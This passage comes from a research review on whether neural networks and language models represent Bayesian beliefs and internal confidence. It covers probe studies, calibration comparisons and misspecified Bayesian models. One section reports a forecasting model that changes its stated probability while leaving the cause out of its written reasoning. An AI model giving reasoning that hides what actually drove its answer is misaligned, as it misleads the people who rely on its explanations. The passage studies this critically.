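| Mamba (updates a running state, depending on the input) | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Network without attention or recurrence | 1.85 | 0.40 |

All four networks were trained on cross-entropy, so a loss that rewards computing the posterior isn't enough to make a network compute it. The transformer's figure of 0.049 is about 650 times that of the version tuned to the hidden Markov task, although the two networks were nearly the same size.

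Agarwal and colleagues limit their main claim to the function from inputs to outputs. They don't claim that the network has a posterior over its own weights, and matching outputs reveals little about the steps in between. On the pairing task, a program that crossed off used outputs and divided the probability equally among the rest would score perfectly without representing a distribution over the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rules. Whether such a program performs Bayesian inference depends on the definition.

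### What counts as a probabilistic representation

The definition matters more for a language model trained on ordinary text. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2, a small open model, a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the mean or the spread varied, its activations lay along smooth curves. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from their position for a mean of 300 towards their position for 700, the output halfway was much too spread out. Moving them along the curve kept the spread roughly right. This is some evidence that the model uses these activations to make its predictions.

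The researchers gave Llama 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of Llama's predictions moved to the new value quickly, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. A Bayesian who assumed a single fixed distribution would have adapted far more slowly, since even 300 numbers after the switch, the average of all the numbers would be only 392. So Llama wasn't doing Bayesian inference under that assumption. But a Bayesian who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly, and one could look for the expected frequency of changes that best fit Llama's predictions.

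In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) point out that someone free to choose the assumptions can describe almost any behaviour as Bayesian, a problem they call model indeterminacy. Abraham Wald published a theorem in 1947 showing, roughly, that every reasonable decision rule is the Bayesian one under some set of assumptions. Requiring the best possible behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because a Bayesian with a bad prior behaves badly, and a flexible enough network can learn the best responses without using probabilities. Lippl and colleagues propose two testable criteria.

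Source invariance requires the representation to depend on how uncertain something is, whatever the cause. A pedestrian may be unsure of a car's speed because of rain or darkness. If a group of neurons responds the same way to any mixture of rain and darkness that leaves the speed equally uncertain, it probably represents uncertainty about speed. If one can tell from the neurons that it is raining, they may just represent rain. The neurons should also respond specifically to uncertainty about speed, not to uncertainty in general.

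Probabilistic task transfer requires other computations to use the uncertainty according to the rules of probability, including on new tasks. Suppose an animal learns, in good visibility, that a reward equals the square of some quantity. If it later estimates the quantity as 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the expected reward is 10² + 2² = 104, not 100. If the animal adjusts by the right amount at levels of uncertainty it never met while learning the rule, its behaviour is hard to explain without probabilities. Researchers would first work out the animal's assumptions from one task and then use them to predict its behaviour on another, so that they couldn't choose assumptions afterwards to fit the results.

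Combining cues, the usual laboratory task, is a poor test by this standard. Lippl and colleagues note that a system could score each possible answer on each cue, add the scores and choose the highest. It would behave exactly like a Bayesian who multiplies likelihoods, although its scores need not be probabilities. Both criteria come in degrees, so a representation can be more or less probabilistic. Researchers also can't test every cause of uncertainty or every task.

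### The network that copied its inputs

Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma had already run a transfer test on artificial networks in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*. Their networks learned nine tasks, taking input from noisy neural populations like those in the bird example. On the cue task, one network trained on just 50 examples, in which both cues were equally weak or equally strong. It then weighted the cues roughly correctly when one was up to five times as strong as the other.

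In the transfer test, Orhan and Ma froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. In the bird example, the first two cues put the bird at 12 with a total of six spikes. If a third cue puts it at 18 with three spikes, the best estimate is (6 × 12 + 3 × 18) / 9 = 14. If the frozen layer passed on only the 12, the larger network could not weight it properly. The larger network performed almost as well as possible, and Orhan and Ma concluded that the frozen layer had largely preserved the width of the posterior as well as its centre.

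Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, found a gap in this argument. If the frozen layer only copies the first two cues, the larger network has all three and can calculate (4 × 10 + 2 × 16 + 3 × 18) / 9, which is also 14. A "copycat" network therefore passes the test without any inference in the frozen layer. A good enough probe will also find the posterior in the copy, since the probe can do the inference itself. If that were enough to show that a layer represents the posterior, the light-sensitive cells in the eye would represent the posterior for every visual task.

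The functional information bottleneck test therefore also requires minimality, meaning that a layer that represents a posterior should contain enough information to recover it and as little else as possible. The test uses one flexible probe to try to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to try to recover the inputs. If the layer is strongly probabilistic, the first probe succeeds and the second fails. A separate test checks for a weaker property, in which the layer may keep other information but a linear probe can read the posterior directly.

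Kalburge and Lengyel applied this to three of the original tasks: combining cues, estimating the sum of two separate quantities, and tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, which the Kalman filter solves exactly. They compared the trained networks with a copycat, a population code built to represent the posterior, and a "mean-oracle", which gives each posterior the correct centre but always the same width.

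On cue combination and sums, the flexible probe recovered the posterior fairly well from the trained networks, but the inputs were about as easy to recover from them as from the copycat. The networks had rearranged their inputs without discarding the information that the posterior leaves out. On the tracking task, the networks discarded more, especially about older measurements, but less than the Kalman filter does. Their posteriors were harder to recover than those of either comparison network, and became harder to recover as training continued. A network with only five hidden units, too few to hold the recent measurements it would need, still tracked well but represented uncertainty no better than the copycat.

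The most revealing case was extrapolation, where networks trained only on weak signals were tested on stronger ones. On cue combination, the posterior was easy to recover early in training. The network then began to compress its inputs, as the test requires, but lost information about the posterior's width. By the end of training, it resembled the mean-oracle.

The weaker property didn't appear consistently either. On cue combination, a linear probe worked on the trained networks, but it also worked on the copycat. On sums, the trained networks' code was more linear than the copycat's but less linear than the population code, and the gap between the linear and flexible probes was about the same as before training. There was little sign of a linear code on tracking. So the frozen-layer result shows that the networks kept the information needed for a posterior, but not whether they computed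 one.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is the loss. Kalburge and Lengyel trained every network to minimise squared error, for which the best answer is the posterior mean. If that mean is 12, the best answer is 12 whether the variance is 1 or 9, so the loss does not directly reward representing the variance. Cross-entropy rewards getting the whole distribution right. Orhan and Ma similarly distinguish their networks with numerical answers, which had a guarantee only for the mean, from those that chose among categories, which output approximate posterior probabilities.

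The extrapolation case fits this explanation well, because the network kept what squared error rewards and lost the rest. But none of these studies changed only the loss, so the explanation is an inference. It also can't be complete, because tracking a moving quantity well should require some measure of uncertainty even under squared error, and the LSTM in the wind tunnels failed on hidden Markov models even though it was trained with cross-entropy. Kalburge and Lengyel list the loss among the factors they hope to study, and they plan to test transformers.

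The two groups of studies also test representations differently. The belief-state studies test whether a simple probe can find the posterior, but not how much else the representation contains. Their probe is still a fairly demanding test. A linear probe on a plain copy of the digits can only add up a separate contribution from each, like the right-hand column of the table above, so it couldn't reproduce the exact fractal. A copycat is therefore unlikely to explain their results. In cue combination, a linear probe is almost no test, because the Bayesian calculation only requires adding spikes and the probe succeeds even on the raw inputs.

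Minimality has the opposite problem. In the cue task, the posterior has only a centre and a width, so a network can discard much of the information in the activity of 100 noisy input neurons. In the two-state example, the four possible pairs of digits lead to four different probabilities of A (0.78, 0.51, 0.40 and 0.18). The exact posterior therefore reveals the digits, and a network that stored only the posterior would look as if it had copied them. The process with two random bits would suit the test better, since it has only 36 belief states and many sequences lead to each one.

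Retaining its inputs is also useful for a language model, because a user may later ask it to quote an earlier sentence. Failing the strong version of the test would therefore provide little evidence about whether the model also computes posteriors. The weaker version seems more relevant for language models, together with evidence that later layers use the information the probe finds.

### Looking for belief states in text

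Natural language has no agreed list of hidden states, so researchers can't calculate a correct posterior for it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a hidden state whose behaviour was known. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

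A linear probe on the new network predicted the exact posterior over the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities. But a probe on a control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first probe's success therefore came from identifying the current direction, which doesn't require information about the order of the directions, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to reflect movement around the ring.

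The network's average activations for each direction gave better evidence that the ring had shaped it. Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, so that traces of a neighbouring direction couldn't produce a ring by themselves. The true order fitted these averages best of the 2,520 possible circular orders, but only in the network trained on the ring.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for belief structures that had not been planted there. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson then grouped features that pointed in related directions and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would. Thirteen groups qualified, and so did three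 comparison groups of randomly chosen features.

Such a shape can arise without any belief state, if separate features just happen to cover different parts of it. Levinson therefore tested whether a position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed, three of them near the corners and four in the interior, with two passing in both places. None of the three random groups passed. (One table caption says that a random group passed in the interior, but the table itself and the text show none.)

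This comparison is weaker than it sounds because only three random groups met the conditions for it. Even if random groups passed as often as the real ones (5 in 13), there would be a 23% chance that none of the three would pass.

Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. Both this intervention and the prediction test supported a belief-like structure in only one group. Its corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person, and its score was 0.42, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. But the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text, and the group failed the prediction test in the interior, where a mixture of states should matter most. The group that predicted best everywhere had no clear interpretation.

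Even if a representation is confirmed to be a mixture, it might not be a belief. A position halfway between "instructions" and "advertising" could mean that the model assigns each a probability of one half, or that the passage is half instructions and half advertising. To tell these apart, researchers would need text with a known hidden state and a way to vary how much evidence the model has for it. Levinson likewise concludes that the next step is to build datasets with reliable labels.

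## What language models hold inside and what they say about their confidence

Even without a correct posterior for comparison, people can often check whether a language model's answer was right. Researchers have used such checks to train probes that estimate, from a model's hidden state, the probability that its answer is correct. These estimates are often more accurate than the model's stated confidence, and several researchers have concluded that models contain information about their own uncertainty that they don't report. Good evidence shows that stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, but it is less clear that the model already contains the better estimate, since the probe may learn it during training.

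### Four sources of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" instead of Canberra. One measure of its confidence is the probability it gave to the token "Sydney", perhaps 0.6. This is a real probability, but it is the probability of writing that word, not of being right. When answers can take any form, the model also splits an answer's probability among different wordings, such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Multiple-choice questions avoid this split because the model only has to produce a letter or a number.

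Another measure is agreement between repeated answers, which is 0.9 if the model says "Sydney" nine times out of ten. A related measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy across groups of answers with the same meaning. Both measure how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look very confident.

Users can ask any chatbot how confident it is, but the answer is also generated text, and it depends on how developers trained the model and how the user words the request.

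A correctness probe has to be trained on answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. A score of 0.4 for "Sydney" is an estimate that four in ten answers with similar hidden states are right. The other three measures don't require marked answers, though people can use them to recalibrate those measures.

### Probes and stated confidence on news forecasts

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events. Given a question and some news articles, the model had to produce a short answer and a probability. It made ten attempts at each of 302 test questions. A probe used activations from layer 21 of 36, taken late in the model's reasoning, to estimate whether the final answer would turn out right.

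The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The model's stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44%. The probe was also better calibrated on two sets of questions from other news sources, with errors of 0.064 against 0.089 on sport and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera stories.

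The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and with competition mathematics. In the two mathematics rows, the alternative is whichever other measure scored best:

| Model and questions | AUROC: alternative | AUROC: probe | ECE: alternative | ECE: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, news | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
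| GLM-4.5-Air, news | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.752 | 0.894 | 0.270 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-8B after calibration training, mathematics | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.125 | 0.143 |

In the top row, the probe was no better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Someone with the past results could have removed much of the calibration error without looking inside the model, by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. The researchers fitted the probe to outcomes but left the stated confidence as the model wrote it, so this comparison doesn't show that the model contained information missing from its stated confidence. In the bottom row, they did recalibrate the stated confidence, and its calibration error was slightly lower than the probe's.

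The better rankings in the other rows are stronger evidence. In some attempts, the GLM models' reasoning already contained the answer or a probability, which a probe could have picked up. Without those attempts, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the second figure could be due to chance. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) found advantages of 0.07 to 0.15 for the best probes on five open models, after the models had answered questions on facts, mathematics and logic.

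It is less clear what the forecasting probe detected. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting whether the articles contained a likely answer. Reasoning also made little difference to a larger version of the forecaster. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, with much the same stated confidence.

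Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time from the prompts. In 460 of 1,303 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, but the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Because the stated probability had changed in all 107 cases, the model did report its new confidence and left only the cause out of its reasoning, although the researchers call the probe a lie detector.

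### How a model produces its stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so while processing its answer and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. In a transformer, the activations at a token can't depend on later tokens, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating.

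The researchers first steered the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. They calculated the list from the difference between the activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding the list at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

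They then copied the line-break activations from a question with a low-confidence answer into one with a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Copying from another high-confidence question didn't lower it in this way, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just the content of another answer.

The researchers also blocked connections between tokens, using a shorter prompt. Blocking the final colon's connections to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its connection to the line break changed up to 21%. This supports the idea that the model forms a rating just after its answer and retrieves it later, but most ratings did not change, so the information probably reaches the colon by other routes too. With the original, longer prompt, blocking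 the line break had no clear effect, perhaps because the tokens in between carried the information.

The stored rating contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Despite this additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Probes could also decode confidence and correctness at positions where changing the activations had no effect, which supports Barez and colleagues' warning about probes.

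### Whether confidence affects what a model does

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their confidence. They first asked models difficult factual questions with four possible answers and recorded the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match past accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline to answer.

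GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which ones it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or wording. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. The researchers measured this confidence before offering the option to decline, so the measurement didn't already reflect a choice to decline.

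To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. It declined 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for acting on it. This split is hard to interpret because their measure of confidence compares the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining. The model declines when declining is the most probable option, so a shift in that measure is almost the same as a change in the decision.

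Finally, they told GPT-4o to decline to answer whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. It declined more often when the threshold was higher, but it didn't follow the rule literally. With a threshold of 46%, it declined half the time when its confidence was 80%, even though it should have answered.

A signal can drive behaviour without being an accurate estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later decided whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

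This gap could appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model showed every answer with a confidence above 0.6 and withheld the rest, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly but would still be wrong about many answers. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

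The activations showed a similar pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that read them just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but a second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Combining the model's stated confidence and token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as the second probe did. For this model, at least, the activations contained much more information than the outputs about whether it would stand by its answer, but little more about whether the answer was correct.

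### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the clearest case that models have information about how likely they are to be right and fail to report it. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran a model 50 times on each question and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's activations before it answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

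The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the model's activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the accuracy and stated-confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy separately from the confidence it states.

Two probes can have directions at right angles and still give related outputs. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads the first would agree perfectly with a probe that reads the second, even though the cosine between their directions is 0. Miao and Ungar tested for this by removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, so most of what it read was separate from the accuracy signal.

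The relationship also depends on the prompt and on how researchers define a direction. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence and −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. They call this change "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may have caused the change.

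Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they recalibrated the probe's estimate and steered the model by the amount needed to make it state that number. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. This confirms that the probe is useful and that steering controls what the model states. But the researchers supplied the number, which they could have shown to the user directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found it on its own.

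### Training consistency into stated confidence

If the information is there, a little training might teach the model to report it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B after publishing a plan for the experiment. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.805 for a probe on its last layer.

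Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As planned, training used only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model could fit them by stating high confidence every time.

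After seeing this result, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back. AUROC on new trivia questions then rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model trained on the real targets gave almost no confidence values except 5% and 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it gave 5% and 77.1% of the time when it gave 95%, so both values were too extreme by about 17 or 18 percentage points. Its accuracy was still down, at 49.7%. The improvement carried over only partly to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

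Cacioli's targets also depended on which answers were correct, so the model was learning from marked answers, just as a probe does. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times is perfectly consistent, but the method would give it a target of 5%. *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration* separates the two sources of information by training confidence on agreement between answers first, then calibrating it with a small number of marked answers.

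### What the probe's number means

Suppose researchers train two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict whether the answer is right and the other whether repeated answers will agree. For "Sydney", a good correctness probe might give 0.2 and a good agreement probe 0.9. The numbers differ only because the researchers chose different labels. As with the probe for rain, neither number is necessarily the model's own degree of belief.

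The same choice arises for stated confidence. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, and answers it gives that consistently are right 60% of the time, 0.9 would report its consistency and 0.6 would be the calibrated figure. A user deciding whether to rely on the answer needs the calibrated figure, though a researcher studying the model may want the other. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that language models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully in words, and that calibrating them to the facts can make them less faithful.

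Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, probes and agreement between repeated answers in five small Qwen2.5 models. Their probes used the hidden state before the model answered to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually worked from a very early layer. But in 9 of 11 tests, a simple classifier that used only the words in the question did at least as well as the probe at that layer. The early probes might, for example, have detected that the question was about an obscure film, without the model having assessed its own knowledge. The best later layers beat the word classifier in all 11 tests, although picking the best of 21 depths favours the probe.

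In a more basic test of stated confidence, Ghosh and colleagues asked a model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The number was only weakly correlated with the label (rank correlation 0.13) and the choice (−0.07). When choosing, the model gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one and got 0 for passing, so it should have answered whenever its probability of being right was above two thirds. Yet it passed on 26.8% of the questions where it had stated at least 90% confidence. Either the stated number wasn't the model's degree of confidence, or the model didn't act on that confidence.

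They also found that calibration error can hide these weaknesses. On 842 questions where all three measures were available, they recalibrated each one and calculated its resolution, which measures how much actual accuracy varies between answers with different confidence scores. Higher resolution is better. The models got 28% of these questions right, so the top row adds a forecaster who always says 0.28:

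| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three real measures, mainly because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement had the highest calibration error but was the most informative, and it took about ten times as much computation as a single answer. The models are small and all from one family, so the ordering may differ for larger ones.

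### Probes on other datasets

A probe could be useful even if the model can't report what the probe measures, just as a thermometer is useful even if patients don't know their own temperature. But many probes fail on new kinds of questions.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared correctness probes with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over this baseline on new datasets, but Gemma's and Qwen's did worse than the baseline on average. Haller and colleagues, cited in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), report that probes can also be sensitive to paraphrases and typos.

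Some probes reverse when tested on a different kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly from layer 4. On negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They may have detected that "Paris" and "France" go together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation correctly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a reversal in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. All its probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a special kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other true and false statements.

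The models may still have a general signal despite these failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets and testing on another raised the scores of Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3B by 23 to 42 percentage points. A probe trained on one dataset can rely on a pattern found only there, while varied data push it towards a signal that the datasets share. But people still have to choose the datasets and mark the answers, and they can't tell how well calibrated the probe is on a new kind of question until they have marked some of those answers too.

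### The defenders' reply

Intervention experiments show that models use some of the information in their activations, which probes alone can't establish. A probe may predict a model's errors only by picking up an incidental pattern, such as whether a question is about an obscure film. But copying activations from one question to another changes the model's stated confidence, and steering changes how many questions it declines. Kumaran also found that steering Gemma 4 along a direction taken from stated confidence shifted its later decisions to show or withhold its answers.

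However, these interventions mostly acted on directions researchers had derived from the model's own confidence or its willingness to answer. The important test for "knows but does not say" is whether strengthening the signal that predicts correctness makes a model decline the particular questions it would get wrong. Steering Gemma 3 did this only slightly. When steering raised the share of questions it declined from 7.0% to 66.5%, its accuracy on the rest rose from 53.7% to 59.2%. It would have answered about half of the extra questions it declined correctly.

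## Which representation holds up on new tasks and conditions

Like probes, other measures of uncertainty can fail on unfamiliar cases. A program that follows the rules of probability exactly can assign a probability close to 1 to a false claim, and a trained network can do part of a calculation correctly on a new case and get the rest wrong.

### A coin missing from the list

Suppose a system assumes that every coin has either a 0.3 or a 0.6 chance of heads. It gives the two possibilities even odds and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. A head is twice as probable under 0.6 as under 0.3, and a tail is 4/7 as probable, so the likelihood ratio is

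(0.6 / 0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

The system is now 99.9% sure that the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. It applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule can only move probability among the hypotheses the system has, and 0.6 fits the tosses less badly than 0.3 does. More data would make the system more confident in this wrong answer. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.6 would be about 10²⁹ to 1.

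The great advantage of such a system is that it can answer kinds of questions it was never trained on. For example, it can calculate the probability of exactly two heads in the next three tosses as 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.43. But the true probability is 0.375, and the error can be larger on other questions. For ten heads in a row, the system's answer is about six times the true probability. The system also gives no sign of the error, because someone who sees only the 99.9% can't distinguish this coin from one that really does land heads 60% of the time.

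### Wider hypotheses and model checks

The obvious remedy is to list more hypotheses. If the system had reserved 1% of its prior for a fair coin and split the rest evenly, the 100 tosses would have raised that 1% to only 13%, because they are 7.7 times as probable with a fair coin as with a 0.6 one. After 1,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the system would be practically certain that the coin was fair. It could instead allow every rate from 0 to 1, which after the 100 tosses gives an estimate of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. This wider system learns more slowly when the short list was right. If the coin had a 0.6 chance of heads, the original system would be nearly certain of the exact rate after 100 tosses, while the wider one would still have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The wider system also assumes that the rate stays constant, so it has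 no hypothesis for a coin whose chance of heads changes as it wears unevenly.

Other remedies widen the model in less obvious ways. Domke's method of having a language model write many probabilistic programs adds hypotheses a designer might not have considered, but it requires running approximate inference on every program. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let a neural network's prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training data, so uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training examples.

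A designer can also check the model by simulating data from it and comparing them with the real data. If the chance of heads were 0.6, about 3% of simulated runs of 100 tosses would have 50 or fewer heads, which is only a modest warning about a hypothesis to which the system assigns a probability of 99.9%. For 500 or fewer heads in 1,000 tosses, the figure would be below one in a billion.

The check can only find problems that affect the chosen comparison. If the tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, a count of heads would not have shown that a fair-coin model was wrong. A failed check also doesn't supply a better model. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, used such checks on their own statistical model of test scores. The bell curve they had assumed fitted one kind of score well. Another kind could produce more extreme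 values, so they kept the curve as an approximation and reported how sensitive the results were to it.

### Evidence in a held-out context

A trained network has no explicit list of hypotheses, but its training may prepare it for only part of a new calculation. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied this in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each.

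The networks learned from groups of three symbols. One symbol showed whether a cause was "plus" or "minus", with equal probability, and the other two showed effects that each matched the cause with probability p. The symbols came in random order. There were three contexts, each with its own symbols and p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). In all but one context, training included predicting the cause after both effects.

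With p = 0.8, one "plus" effect makes the odds of a "plus" cause 4 to 1. Two "plus" effects make the odds 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, and one effect of each kind leaves them even. A belief network would get this right in every context because it would multiply the odds from its tables, even for a question no one had asked before.

One direction in the transformers' activations showed which value of the cause the evidence favoured, and it worked the same way in the held-out context. But it encoded only the sign of the evidence. It was no stronger after two "plus" effects than after one, and it was zero when the effects disagreed.

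The network added the amount later, in its final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size. The activations were smaller after two agreeing effects than after one, so dividing by their size amplified the belief. In the held-out context, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the network gave the second effect too little weight. Its predictions in that context were about ten times as far from the exact probabilities as its predictions overall, though still much closer than a random baseline.

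Mohammadpour and Franke also pushed the activations along the belief direction, and the predictions for the cause and the missing effect changed together, roughly in the proportion Bayes' rule requires. This is good evidence that the network used the direction as a belief about the cause. However, the held-out context was not very new, because the networks had seen all its symbols and had learned to predict the cause from either effect alone. When Kalburge and Lengyel's networks moved from weak signals to strong ones, they kept the centre of the posterior but lost its width.

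### Two modes of task inference

How a network handles a completely new task depends partly on how varied its training tasks were. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from many hidden tasks. In the simplest experiment, each task was a die with its own bias, and the network had to estimate the probability of each face on the next roll from the rolls so far.

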